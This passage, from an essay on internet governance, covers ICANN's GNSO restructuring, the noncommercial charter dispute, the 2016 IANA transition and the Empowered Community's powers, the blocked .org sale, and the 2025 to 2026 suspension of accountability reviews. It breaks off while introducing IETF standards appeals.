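| Registrars | 6 | 3 of 7 in the contracted house |
| Commercial users | 9 | 6 of 13 in the non-contracted house |
| Noncommercial users | 3 | 6 of 13 in the non-contracted house |
| Nominating Committee | 3 | 1 in each house |

Commercial users lost a third of their seats and noncommercial users doubled theirs. Blocking power changed even more unevenly. Under the old two-thirds rule, 10 of the 27 votes could stop a proposal. Registries and registrars together had enough votes to do so, and still do. The commercial constituencies were one vote short, and the noncommercial constituency was seven short. With two houses, the commercial and noncommercial groups are each one vote short within their house. The least powerful constituency gained the most, which is hard to reconcile with the idea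 of a takeover by insiders.

The Nominating Committee lost one of its three votes on the GNSO Council. The business constituency opposed giving the committee's third appointee a vote in either house, and the working group's compromise was a seat without a vote. In August most directors seemed to want all three appointees to vote, but they could not agree on where to put the third. They accepted the compromise on 1 October, as ICANN's *GNSO Council Restructuring* (2008) records. Paul Twomey, then ICANN's president, had told the board that some members might expect these appointees to side with the noncommercial group and leave those members in a permanent minority.

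### The dispute over the noncommercial charter

The noncommercial users had won six council seats, but they still had to agree with the board on how to fill them. The Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC) wanted organisations and individuals to join the new stakeholder group directly and elect its councillors together. ICANN's staff and a board committee preferred to build the group from constituencies. Under ICANN's *Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) Transitional Charter* (2009), the board would approve each constituency, and an executive committee would allocate the council seats or run elections for them.

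The board imposed this charter on 30 July 2009. ICANN (2009) gave equitable representation of new constituencies as a reason for revising the groups' drafts. Ten directors voted in favour and three against. Another director, who had missed the vote, recorded her dissent over the board's role in making appointments. The board was to fill three of the six noncommercial seats for the transition.

NCUC's *Call to the ICANN Board to Correct Problems with the NCSG Charter* (2009) argued that the board's model would cause infighting and let a few executive committee members capture the group. It pointed out that the charters given to registries and registrars required no constituencies. ICANN had said that noncommercial participation was "not yet sufficiently diverse or robust" to fill all six seats. NCUC replied that it had 142 members in 48 countries and that, according to the LSE review, it had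 sent a larger number of different people to the council than any other constituency.

The LSE evidence partly supported each side. It described NCUC's geographical diversity as relatively strong but listed noncommercial users among the four constituencies with narrow participation. A long membership list does not show how many members help to write policy. Even so, narrow participation was a weak reason for the board to choose NCUC's councillors when business constituencies with the same problem chose their own.

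In its partisan history *Civil Society ICANN*, the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil-society network that belonged to NCUC, later accused the board's appointees of abandoning noncommercial users in an important election for a board seat. However, at least one appointee had ties to the constituency. ICANN's list of councillors includes Rafik Dammak among the appointees, and his name also appears under NCUC's letter of protest.

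NCUC had to appeal to the board that had overruled it, and it also planned to complain to the ombudsman. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was loosening its supervision of ICANN. On 30 September 2009 it replaced its general oversight agreement with the Affirmation of Commitments, which relied on periodic reviews by teams from ICANN's community. The department kept a separate contract covering the root zone. The Affirmation did not prescribe how to divide the GNSO's seats, and the new council took office in October.

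The board reconsidered and approved a permanent charter in June 2011 (ICANN, *Board Resolution*, 2011). The noncommercial group's later charter, published by ICANN, makes members the "primary unit of authority" and lets them vote directly on council seats across the whole group, as NCUC had asked in 2009.

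## The end of US government stewardship of ICANN in 2016 and the powers given to the community

After 2009, the US Commerce Department still held a contract with ICANN covering the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the traditional name for ICANN's work on the root zone, numeric addresses and protocol codes. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and ICANN's own community received legal powers over the board instead of an outside body taking the department's place.

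### What the contract let the US government do

The contract gave the department a role in daily operations. If a country wanted to change the servers for its domain, ICANN processed the request. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, then checked and authorised the change before Verisign, which maintains the root zone file, carried it out.

The department had greater power when the contract expired, because it could then give the work to someone else. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled its tender for a new contract, saying that no bid met its requirements. ICANN, which had bid, won the contract only in a second round that July.

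BTW Media, a trade news site, describes what ended in 2016 as "an external counterparty with a renewal decision". ICANN's contract with the US Department of Commerce did not let the department overturn individual policies, but the board had good reason to take the department's complaints seriously because ICANN could lose its role in managing the root zone. Critics objected that one government held this power over a worldwide network. When the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) announced in March 2014 that it intended to give up the contract, it ruled out any government-led replacement for its role.

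An affiliate of ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), now does the IANA work under contract to ICANN. ICANN is therefore the customer, as the US Department of Commerce used to be, but it also controls the contractor. Community teams review PTI's work on names every few years, and a further process allows proposals to move that work elsewhere. ICANN's board can reject such a proposal, but the community can require it to reconsider.

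### Why the community did not become a member

From 2014 to 2016, a working group from ICANN's community designed a replacement for the US Commerce Department's oversight. One early proposal, published in CircleID (2015), would have amended the bylaws to let the community overturn certain board decisions and recall directors who performed badly.

Such rights have little effect unless somebody can enforce them in court. In a California nonprofit corporation, the enforcer is often a member, who has rights under state law to vote, inspect records and sue. ICANN has no members in this sense. The working group considered making a single community body ICANN's only member, but the final settlement rejected that design, as BTW Media reports. It made the body ICANN's "sole designator" instead. Under California law, a designator can choose and remove directors but lacks a member's other rights.

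BTW Media attributes the refusal to the designers' not wanting a mass-membership corporation, their fear that participants would take on uncertain legal duties, and the lack of any way they could see to register the world's internet users. The trouble with registration in 2000 supports the last point. But a design with one member would have needed no register and created no mass membership. The better argument against that design is that a member's rights come from statute, so ICANN could not fully limit them in its bylaws.

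### The Empowered Community and its nine powers

The designator is the Empowered Community, a nonprofit association under California law. It consists of five groups, which the bylaws call decisional participants: the ASO, the ccNSO, the GNSO, the ALAC and the GAC. The two technical advisory committees are not part of it. The association has no property or staff, and its address is ICANN's office. Each participant sends a representative who passes on notices and counts decisions, and may act only on the participant's instructions.

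The Empowered Community must designate as ICANN directors whomever the Nominating Committee and the other groups nominate, but it has real power to remove them. Before taking office, every director except the president signs a letter acknowledging this power and resigning in advance, effective upon removal. The Empowered Community can also sue ICANN to enforce its rights, and the bylaws bar ICANN from responding that the association does not legally exist.

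ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* (2017) lists nine powers:

1. Reject the budgets of ICANN and IANA, and ICANN's operating and strategic plans.
2. Reject changes to ordinary bylaws.
3. Approve changes to the articles of incorporation and to specially protected "fundamental" bylaws, and major sales of ICANN's assets.
4. Appoint and remove individual directors, except the president.
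5. Recall the entire board, except the president.
6. Reject certain decisions about how PTI is governed.
7. Make the board reconsider its rejection of recommendations from reviews of PTI.
8. Start a reconsideration request, mediation or an independent review in the community's name.
9. Inspect records and have allegations investigated.

According to BTW Media, an investigation requires three participants to act together on a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement. The listed powers let the community block the board's actions or replace the board, but not write a budget, propose a bylaw or direct the staff.

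### From petition to decision

Suppose the board adopts a budget and an internet user thinks it neglects security. The user has 21 days to persuade one of the five participants to accept a petition, under that participant's own rules. Someone should normally have raised the issue already, when ICANN asked for comments on the budget. The participant that accepts the petition then has seven days to find a second participant to support the petition. If no other participant does, the petition ends, as the ALAC's petitions of 2025 and 2026 did.

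Once a petition has a second supporter, the community holds a public forum with the board, usually within 21 days or at ICANN's next public meeting. The participants make no decision at the forum, but then have another 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain. Silence counts as abstention. The whole process takes up to 70 days if the forum is not delayed until a public meeting.

| Decision | Needed to reach a forum | Final support (of 5) | Objections allowed |
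|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget | Petitioner and 1 other | 4 | 1 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | Petitioner and 1 other | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a fundamental bylaw change | Board proposal | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a major asset sale | Board proposal | 4 | 1 |
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Petitioner and 1 other | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the board | Petitioner and 2 others | 4 | 1 |

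A director nominated by a supporting organisation or the At-Large community is easier to remove, because that group can do so alone, by a three-quarters majority under its own rules. For some changes to ordinary bylaws, the three supporters must include the supporting organisation whose policy work led to the change.

When a decision needs the support of four of the five participants, the limit on objections has no effect, because only one participant is left to object. Two abstentions are enough to stop the community from rejecting a budget or removing the board. The limit does matter when only three supporters are needed. A fundamental bylaw change passes if three participants support it and two abstain, but fails if those two object. An unsure participant that abstains therefore helps the board keep its budget, but does not obstruct a bylaw change that three others support.

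Some participants also need broad agreement before they can act. According to the NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*, the ASO's representative can act only with the consensus of the five members of the regional registries' executive council. A single registry can therefore keep the ASO from supporting a petition.

BTW Media defends the high thresholds as a protection against capture, since an organised interest would find it hard to control several different bodies. The thresholds also protect the board when one group has good reason to challenge it. A board recall would disrupt ICANN's work, so requiring four participants to support it is reasonable. The rule that two participants must agree before anyone can hold a forum is harder to justify, because the forum might persuade the second participant.

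### A vote for governments

The noncommercial group accepted much of the working group's plan but opposed giving governments a vote. In its 2015 dissent, reproduced in CircleID's *Supporting Organizations Marginalized in ICANN Accountability Proposal*, the group objected that the plan would turn the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) from an adviser into a decision-maker on fundamental matters, including ICANN's governance. It also complained that the public would have only nine days to comment on the third draft once translations were available.

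The dissent used the board as its standard for the proper balance of power. ICANN's groups directly nominate seven directors, of whom the supporting organisations choose six and the GAC none. In the Empowered Community, the supporting organisations have three of the five votes and the advisory committees have two, one of which belongs to the GAC. The supporting organisations therefore have 60 per cent of the votes, compared with 86 per cent of the directly nominated directors, and governments have a fifth of the votes.

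The three supporting organisations therefore cannot reject a budget or recall the board without the support of the ALAC or the GAC, even if all three agree. Governments still cannot pass or block a decision alone, so the group's description of the change as "dangerous" looks overstated. But the group was right that governments had gained a share in decisions, which the board's structure denied them.

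The final 2016 design kept the Governmental Advisory Committee's (GAC's) vote but limited it. If consensus advice from the GAC was a material reason for a board action, the GAC cannot vote when the community challenges that action, and the thresholds change to allow for its absence. For a board recall, the threshold changes only if an independent panel has found that the board broke its articles or bylaws in following the advice.

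The limit prevents governments from helping to decide a challenge to their own advice. It does not resolve the noncommercial group's wider objection, because the GAC can still vote on budgets, bylaws and directors in every other case.

### The Independent Review Process

A person or company directly harmed by an alleged breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws can file a claim under the Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration, without the support of the five groups that make up the Empowered Community. The Empowered Community itself, a supporting organisation or an advisory committee can also file. The process excludes disputes over numeric addresses, protocol codes and who should run a country-code domain.

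The bylaws provide for a standing panel of at least seven legal experts, whom ICANN's groups nominate and the board confirms. The claimant and ICANN each pick one panellist to hear a case, and those two pick the third. If no standing panel exists, the parties choose panellists from elsewhere.

The panel examines the facts afresh and declares whether ICANN broke its own rules. It can recommend that ICANN suspend a decision, and an emergency panellist can order temporary relief if the claimant shows, among other things, that later remedies would come too late. The panel may not replace a reasonable business judgment with its own on matters of directors' duties to the corporation. ICANN pays the panel's costs, but claimants normally pay for their own lawyers. ICANN pays for both sides when the Empowered Community brings a case.

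The 2023 bylaws describe the result as final and binding to the extent the law allows. Under them, the claimant can ask a court to enforce the result if the board rejects it. The community has since approved amendments to the sections on reconsideration and independent review, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025).

In *Afilias v. ICANN*, a dispute over the domain ending .web, the panel ruled against ICANN but left the decision about who should get the domain to ICANN's board. A company called Nu Dotco had won the right to .web at auction in 2016 with a bid of $135 million, using money from Verisign, which runs .com. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this arrangement broke the auction's rules, and filed its claim in November 2018. In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by moving towards a contract with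 Nu Dotco without first deciding whether the complaint was sound. The panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or give .web to Afilias. The case took two and a half years, in a process that should take six months.

### The attempted sale of .org

The largest public test of ICANN's accountability after 2016 was the proposed sale of Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that had run .org since 2003. On 13 November 2019, PIR announced that its owner, the nonprofit Internet Society, had agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. ICANN was not a party to the sale. Murphy (2020), in *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate, California AG says billion-dollar deal*, puts the price at $1.13 billion.

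PIR would have become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. It reported revenue of nearly $95 million for 2018 and passed more than $48 million of that to the Internet Society. The society would have exchanged this yearly income for an endowment of about $1 billion.

PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent. ICANN's staff asked PIR for more information three times, and the two sides extended the deadline five times. Opponents included the ALAC, members of Congress and 824 nonprofits that signed a joint letter. Protesters brought a petition to ICANN's office in Los Angeles.

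PIR and Ethos offered to cap price increases until June 2027 and to create a stewardship council that could veto changes to policies on free expression and users' data. They would have written these promises into PIR's contract with ICANN.

California's attorney general supervises the state's charities, including ICANN. On 23 January 2020 the office of Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, sent ICANN a subpoena. A week later ICANN (2020) announced his inquiry and acknowledged that he regulated it. On 15 April, just before ICANN's board was due to decide, he sent a letter entitled *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020), urging it to reject the takeover.

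Becerra argued from ICANN's articles of incorporation, which commit it to the public interest in a stable internet. He objected that little was known about Ethos's investors or plans, and that PIR would have to pay taxes and repay its loan, which he put at $300 million, with income from services it had not identified. If PIR ran short of money, it might cut its operations. The contract also presumed renewal, so a poor owner would be hard to replace. He wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect nonprofits.

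Domain Name Wire reported that ICANN took the item off the board's agenda and obtained an extension to 4 May. On 30 April the board refused its consent. The directors' reasons, given in ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), overlapped heavily with Becerra's. They objected that the loan would serve the seller and the investors rather than .org, and that Ethos had never run a registry. They also doubted the stewardship council, because PIR's own board would approve its members and ICANN would have to enforce its role. The board left PIR free to apply again with better answers.

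### Whether the community or the state stopped it

The directors called Becerra's letter "one aspect of support" for their decision and denied that it required that decision. They had reasons for caution before he intervened. They had begun to question PIR in December, and Pennsylvania's authorities had not yet approved PIR's conversion into a company. Nobody outside the board can know how it would have voted in mid-April without the letter.

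The timing still suggests that the letter mattered a great deal, because the board was ready to vote and stopped when the letter arrived. Domain Name Wire wrote that the attorney general, unlike the other opponents, "has teeth". He could take ICANN to court for departing from its charitable purposes, and he had hinted that he might.

A year earlier, in 2019, ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices when it renewed PIR's contract, although by Becerra's count more than 3,000 comments opposed the change and six people supported it. Public opposition without a regulator's backing had not changed ICANN's decision on the same registry, though a price rule is easier to reverse than a sale.

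None of the community's nine powers applied to the sale of PIR. The power over asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, and PIR belonged to the Internet Society. The community could have threatened to recall the board, but a recall needs the support of four participants and could take 70 days, by which time the sale might have closed. Namecheap, a registrar, used ICANN's internal reconsideration procedure, which is open to anyone affected, to challenge ICANN's alleged lack of openness about how it would judge the sale. The board denied the request on 20 May, as ICANN's *Consideration of BAMC's Recommendation on Reconsideration Request 20-1* (2020) records, three weeks after it had refused the sale.

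The community's opposition still had an effect, partly through the state's attorney general. Becerra cited the ALAC's advice and the nonprofits' letter, and the board acknowledged that this opposition strengthened his case. Most plausibly, his involvement made it risky for the board to ignore the community's objections.

That outcome troubled some who welcomed it. A commentary in CircleID (2020) urged ICANN to refuse the sale on its merits and not because the attorney general had asked, since other governments would also like to control the domain name system. Ethos said that the refusal set "a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020). The episode also showed that ICANN was still subject to government authority after its federal contract ended, because it remained a California charity answerable to the state's attorney general, whom only Californians elect. His authority covers ICANN's charitable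 purposes, and he might not have taken an interest in a dispute with less bearing on nonprofits.

### A routine approval in 2026

The Empowered Community works much more smoothly when nobody disagrees. Its first public forum, in June 2017, dealt with a plan to move reconsideration requests to a new board committee (Digital Watch, *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments*, 2017). In 2026 the Community considered changes to the reviews of IANA's work.

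The bylaws had required a review of PTI's work on names every five years, counted from the previous review team's first meeting. The amendment counts the five years from the delivery of that team's final report. A separate customer committee monitors PTI's performance, and ICANN must now review that committee's effectiveness every five years. The earlier interval was two years according to ICANN's *Fundamental Bylaws Amendments on IANA-Related Reviews and CSC Charter Update* (2026), but three according to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*. The amendments also let the committee have alternate members.

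Nine groups and individuals commented, including six ICANN groups, all of which supported the changes. One individual warned that a deadlocked review could postpone the next one indefinitely, and proposed starting each review no more than seven years after the previous team met. ICANN replied that it could not add such a limit without community discussion, and that the community could still call a special review.

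The board approved the amendments on 3 May, the community held its forum in June, and the decision period ended on 2 July. Four participants supported the changes, one more than necessary, and the GAC abstained. CADE reports that the ASO supported the changes after finding that they would not affect numeric addresses. Its vote indicated that it had no objection, and was hardly a judgment on how often PTI should be inspected.

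The changes were minor and may well save volunteers' time, but they also made the reviews less frequent. If a review takes 18 months, the next one now starts six and a half years after the first began instead of five. These reviews are part of what replaced the Commerce Department's power to withhold renewal, and ICANN's board and community could lengthen the interval between them without outside consent.

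## ICANN's suspended accountability reviews, 2025 and 2026

Besides reviews of IANA's work, ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of the whole organisation and of most of the groups inside it. By May 2025 ICANN had postponed almost all of these, and a year later its board amended the bylaws to permit the delay. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents individual users, tried to stop this twice, without allies both times.

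### Two kinds of review

Community teams carry out Specific Reviews, which cover ICANN as a whole. The bylaws list four subjects: accountability and transparency, the security and stability of the domain name system, the directory of who has registered which name, and competition and consumer choice when new domain endings appear. These reviews grew out of the 2009 Affirmation of Commitments.

Independent examiners carry out Organizational Reviews, each covering one supporting organisation, advisory committee or other unit. According to ICANN's web page *Accountability*, the examiners ask whether the unit has a continuing purpose, whether its structure or operations should change, and whether it is accountable to the people it serves. An examiner can therefore conclude that a unit should not exist. An early example was the London School of Economics' 2006 study of the GNSO. The Governmental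 Advisory Committee (GAC) is exempt and arranges its own reviews.

Under the bylaws, Organizational Reviews should take place at least every five years, "based on feasibility as determined by the Board", a phrase that gives the board some discretion over their timing.

### How the reviews stopped

Reviews often overlapped, and since at least 2018 ICANN had been looking for ways to reduce the burden on its volunteers. In May 2020, the third accountability review proposed that each supporting organisation and advisory committee, along with the Nominating Committee, assess itself under a Continuous Improvement Program instead of undergoing an outside review. A new Holistic Review would then check these self-assessments and whether each body still had a purpose. The board approved the idea in November 2020 on condition that the first Holistic Review be a pilot, according to ICANN's *Pilot Holistic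 Review (PHR) Project*.

The board postponed the old reviews before the new ones were in place. It deferred the GNSO's Organizational Review in June 2021 and the other six Organizational Reviews in June 2022. The fourth accountability review was due to begin in 2024, but on 29 April of that year the board deferred it for up to twelve months and started the pilot Holistic Review.

In February 2025 the pilot's leaders told a board committee that they were struggling to carry out their mandate. They disagreed about the pilot's purpose, and they were supposed to design a check on the units' self-assessments, which the units had not yet designed. In March they suggested splitting the work into two efforts, one to check the self-assessments and another to examine ICANN's structure.

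The twelve months ended with no accountability review under way. Three weeks later, on 19 May 2025, the board extended the deferral without setting a new date. It also ended the pilot Holistic Review and postponed all Organizational Reviews until the units had completed one cycle of self-assessment. In *Update on ICANN Reviews*, a letter to the heads of the groups, board chair Sinha (2025) estimated that a cycle would take three years. The GNSO's review, deferred in 2021, could therefore not resume before about 2028.

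### Whether the board had good reasons

The board argued in ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) that reviews had become too much for the people doing them. Several were running or pending at once, participants found it hard to tell them apart, and seven recommendations from the third accountability review were still in progress five years after its report. The board gave no figures for cost or volunteers' time, so the size of the burden is hard to judge. But the registries and the country-code managers had also complained, and both had asked ICANN to reconsider what it reviewed and why.

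The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group, often a critic of ICANN, also accepted much of the diagnosis. It later wrote that broad Specific Reviews can become unwieldy, duplicate other work, and give people who lost a policy dispute a chance to reopen it.

ALAC drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that unfinished recommendations from earlier reviews were a reason to examine ICANN's performance, which is what an accountability review does. The third review had also asked the fourth to consider the future of the reviews on security and on the registration directory. ICANN could have used the postponed review to begin reforming the system. The board replied that starting the review then would add to the confusion and overlap.

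The evidence of fatigue justifies a shorter review, or one delayed by a year or two, but it is weaker support for a deferral with no end date. Past reviews had also brought results, and the board itself credited them with its practice of publishing the reasons for its decisions and the briefing papers behind them.

The legal position was less open to dispute. The board admitted a "continued variance from the Bylaws' mandated timing" of the accountability review. By then it had not amended the bylaws and had only passed resolutions postponing a duty they imposed on it.

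### ALAC's petition of 2025

On 31 May 2025, Crépin-Leblond (2025) warned ALAC's mailing list that a core accountability measure was being "simply cast aside" and that there might be only three days left to act. On 19 June, ALAC asked the other members of the Empowered Community to help it make the board reconsider. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, this was the first attempt to use the Empowered Community against the board.

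The petition needed three votes in favour and no more than one against by 10 July. It attracted no support, and the country-code organisation, the ccNSO, objected. The GNSO Council had a motion to withhold support but postponed the vote until August, after the deadline. The address organisation and the governments took no public position. ALAC later complained that the others had dismissed its petition "without explanation", but the ccNSO had explained its objection. It argued that constant reviewing was a "vicious cycle" and that the community should stop and assess the system before starting another review.

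The groups that could enforce the duty had their own reasons not to, and most shared the board's wish for a pause. Every member of the Empowered Community except the GAC was also due for an Organizational Review, and the board recorded that each affected group, including ALAC, had supported deferring its own review. The groups' members would also have had to supply volunteers for the accountability review.

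After ICANN suspended its own mandatory review by resolution, ALAC could still have filed a claim under the Independent Review Process, and a panel might well have found a breach, given the board's admission. The duty was therefore not strictly unenforceable, but enforcing it depended on a volunteer committee being willing to start an expensive legal case against the organisation that supports its work.

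### An amendment to end the breach

The leaders of ICANN's groups drew up a charter for a new body, the Review of Reviews Cross Community Group, and the board approved it on 5 September 2025. The group's task was to evaluate the whole review system and propose a better one. It has 20 members: two from each of the seven supporting organisations and advisory committees, two board directors, two ICANN staff and two expert advisers. The board and staff, whose work the reviews examine, therefore hold four places.

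ICANN was still missing its deadlines while the group worked. The proposed solution was a Transition Article, a temporary addition to the bylaws that would pause the duty to hold Specific Reviews. ICANN's *Draft of Transition Article to Address Specific Reviews* (2025) included a pause of 24 or 30 months as one option. The version ICANN published for comment in February 2026 proposed a shorter pause of 12 months, which could be extended to 24. If no new system was in place when the pause ended, the accountability review would have to start within 90 days and the others would follow at intervals.

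Thirteen groups and individuals commented on the article. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) describes general support for a path to bring the organisation "back into Bylaws compliance". That description is odd, since ICANN would comply by changing the rule instead of holding the reviews. Several supporters were uneasy about this. The noncommercial group backed the article only as a limited measure and did not want ICANN to use such articles as a general way to suspend its obligations. ALAC also asked that the article set no precedent.

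The article replaced an indefinite delay with a limit, which is one argument in its favour. The board approved it on 3 May 2026. Because it was an ordinary amendment, it would stand unless the Empowered Community rejected it.

### ALAC's petition of 2026

ALAC signed a petition for rejection on 1 June, the last possible day. In its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that a pause of 24 months plus the 90 days could delay the start of the next accountability review by 27 months. If the review took a year, its recommendations might not appear until September 2029, more than nine years after the last ones. ALAC objected that the board was changing its obligations only after failing to meet them. It also accused ICANN of putting a new round of domain endings, which would bring in revenue, ahead of its reviews, but gave no figures on how ICANN divided its resources.

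The petition was tougher than ALAC's earlier comments. In April ALAC had accepted the 90 days, and according to ICANN, no commenter had called the 24-month limit too long. ALAC had asked for the pause to count from September 2025, which would have ended it about eight months sooner. ALAC said the final text reflected few, if any, of its recommendations, but the staff said they would probably remove one proposed ground for extending the pause that ALAC had questioned.

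ALAC needed one other group to join its petition by 8 June, but the GNSO Council declined on 7 June. Chew (2026) reports in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition* that several of the council's groups agreed with some of the concerns, but not strongly enough to join. The intellectual property constituency, in a message that Chew forwarded, called the existing situation an "open-ended Bylaws breach" and argued that the article at least put limits on it. Rejecting the article might delay the reviews further.

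The regional internet registries asked their communities for views on the petition and received none in favour, so the Address Supporting Organization (ASO) also declined to support it (ASO, 2026, *Follow-up notice to the RIR community*). Neither the ccNSO nor the governments gave notice of support. The petition lapsed automatically at the deadline, and the article stood (Wheeler, 2026, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period and Draft Rejection Process Termination*).

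Judging by the constituency's argument, the community's power to reject bylaw amendments has a weakness. Rejecting an amendment keeps the existing rule in force but doesn't make anyone obey it. If ALAC had won, the old deadlines would have remained, but the board was already missing them.

### The new system proposed in June 2026

ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report*, published on 25 June 2026, recommends keeping a strong review system with fewer fixed reviews. The table shows what would happen to each part of the old system. The dates of the last reports come from ALAC's petition.

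| Review | Last report | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and transparency | May 2020 | Every five years |
| Security and stability | January 2021 | A possible topic for the accountability review, with occasional decisions on whether to hold a separate review |
| Registration directory | September 2019 | Same as for security |
| Competition and consumer choice | 2018 | A decision within two years of the first new endings, then on demand |
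| Structure of ICANN as a whole | None (pilot ended in 2025) | Every 15 years, though some participants prefer ten |
| Individual units | Varies | Self-assessment, if the pilot succeeds |

The community could also request a review of an urgent matter at any time, with the support of at least five of the seven supporting organisations and advisory committees. The review system itself could be reviewed every ten years.

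A standing Reviews Scoping Committee would coordinate all this. It would include one leader from each of the seven groups, a director, a member of ICANN's staff and the leaders of the previous accountability review. Before each accountability review, every group and the board could suggest up to three topics. The committee would remove topics that were outside ICANN's mission, too vague, already under study or a matter for policymaking, and would estimate the cost of the rest. After public comment, a topic would need the endorsement of five groups, so any three could block it.

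The community review team would have 27 members: three from each of the seven groups, three from the board and three from the staff. The six board and staff members would come from the institutions under examination.

The draft would make it harder to defer a review. The committee would have to recommend the deferral, giving reasons and a new start date, and five of the seven groups would have to agree. The draft suggests requiring six for a second deferral and allows no third. The first could last up to 18 months and the second up to 12. In 2025 the board postponed the review and ALAC had to find allies to challenge it, whereas the draft would require those who want a delay to win support for it.

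Even so, nine years could pass between two reports without ICANN breaking any rule: six months for the board to act on the first report, five years before the next review is due, 30 months if the groups defer that review twice, and a year for the review team to finish its work. That is close to the gap ALAC called unacceptable. The limits would also be in the same bylaws as the deadline that the board missed in 2024.

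### What the commenters disputed

ICANN received 23 comments on the draft, including one from its own board and one from its staff. Most supported the general design, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). Commenters were most concerned about the Scoping Committee. Several thought it might end up controlling which reviews happen. The board was among those who wanted clearer rules on how the committee would make decisions. At least two commenters raised the possibility that the board's and staff's representatives should sometimes abstain from voting.

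The noncommercial group objected to giving the GNSO a single seat, because one person would have to represent both the companies and the civil society groups inside it. It suggested making the committee temporary. Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, supported the committee, arguing that elected leaders answer to their own groups. It expected the GNSO's representative to consult all of the GNSO's parts.

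Commenters also disagreed about whether security needs its own review. Several of ICANN's groups wanted to keep a separate one because a broad accountability review might give security too little attention or attract fewer specialists. The draft proposes asking the groups, two years after the board acts on each accountability review, whether a separate review is needed. The question would alternate between security and the registration directory, and because a full cycle lasts about six and a half years, the groups would be asked about each subject roughly every 13 years. The Security and Stability Advisory Committee nevertheless accepted the plan as a compromise. Public Interest Registry opposed even this step because the accountability review could cover security.

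In February, the group planned to send the board its final report in August 2026 (ICANN, *Review of Reviews Cross Community Group*, 2026). After comments closed on 4 August, it decided to publish a second draft for further public input instead. The groups that appointed its members must then confirm their support, the board must respond, and the bylaws must change. ICANN will have to extend the pause unless all of this happens by about the middle of 2027.

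### What replaces the outside examiner

In May 2025 the board kept the self-assessments but ended the Holistic Review that was meant to check them. It ended the review because there were no completed self-assessments to examine. But the outside examinations had also stopped, so no independent scrutiny remained.

The Review of Reviews group first planned to restore a regular check, in which reviewers would confirm that units had followed the programme's framework, test whether the evidence supported the units' conclusions, and follow up on promised actions. The group later decided that it was too early to build a permanent system around a pilot. Its draft instead proposes a single review at the end of the first cycle to decide whether the programme should continue.

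The question of whether a unit should exist would move to the new Structural Review, normally held only every 15 years. Outside experts would study changes in ICANN's environment, while a working group from the community would assess the structure itself and could propose merging or abolishing units. Any recommendation to change an existing supporting organisation or advisory committee would go to that body as advice, which it could reject if it gave reasons. A body could therefore refuse its own abolition, at least at that stage.

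Members who assess their own unit know where its procedures fail, and they are more likely to carry out changes they have chosen. Self-assessment is well suited to finding out why a working group is slow, but poorly suited to questions on which a unit's strongest members have something to lose. For example, registries and registrars would have had little reason to raise the matter of their own double votes, which the London School of Economics criticised in 2006.

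An outside review does not guarantee a remedy. The noncommercial group says it complained more than a decade ago about its small share of seats on the Nominating Committee, and that the board told it to wait for the committee's review. The review recognised the imbalance, but ICANN never corrected it. The group now proposes using the same complaint to test the new system. Under self-assessment, the Nominating Committee, including the commercial delegates who benefit from the imbalance, would examine its own composition.

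## The IETF and W3C: internet and web standards without reserved seats for interests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) have no seats reserved for named interests. ICANN does, and it argues over how many each interest should have. The IETF writes the protocols behind email and web traffic. The W3C writes standards for web pages and browsers, and gives each paying member one vote.

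### Rough consensus in the IETF

Participants in the IETF's working groups speak for themselves, although employers pay most of them. Resnick, who worked for Qualcomm at the time, explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that the IETF could hardly hold a vote because it has no formal members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote.

An IETF working group looks for "rough consensus". Its chair asks for objections and the reasons behind them, then judges whether the group has dealt with each one. The group can go ahead despite an objection if it has considered the problem and has a good reason not to fix it. At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows where to start the discussion, and it resembles a vote less than a show of hands does.

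Resnick gives two examples of how little the number of supporters should matter. In the first, 100 people support a protocol while a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the second, a small group of experts settles on a well-tested algorithm, and the one dissenter recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in support of a different algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may then find rough consensus for the experts' choice, with five people in favour and 100 against.

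This is a good defence against a company that sends a crowd, but a weaker one against a company that pays ten skilled engineers to take part for years, because they will be able to answer the chair's questions. It also depends heavily on the chair, who may work for a company with a stake in the result. Resnick admits that practice often falls short, with majorities winning "without consideration of minority concerns". His document sets out principles but does not bind chairs to follow them.

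### Approval and appeals

A working group's standard needs the approval of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose area directors each supervise part of the IETF's work. The IESG first invites comments from anyone, normally for at least two weeks. It then judges the document's technical quality and whether the IETF as a whole has reached consensus on it.

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the appeals that are still in use. Any individual can dispute a working group's recommendation, even without having taken part in the group. The objector must argue either that the group did not adequately consider their views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the work. The dispute can then go through these stages:

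| Who hears it | What they can do | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
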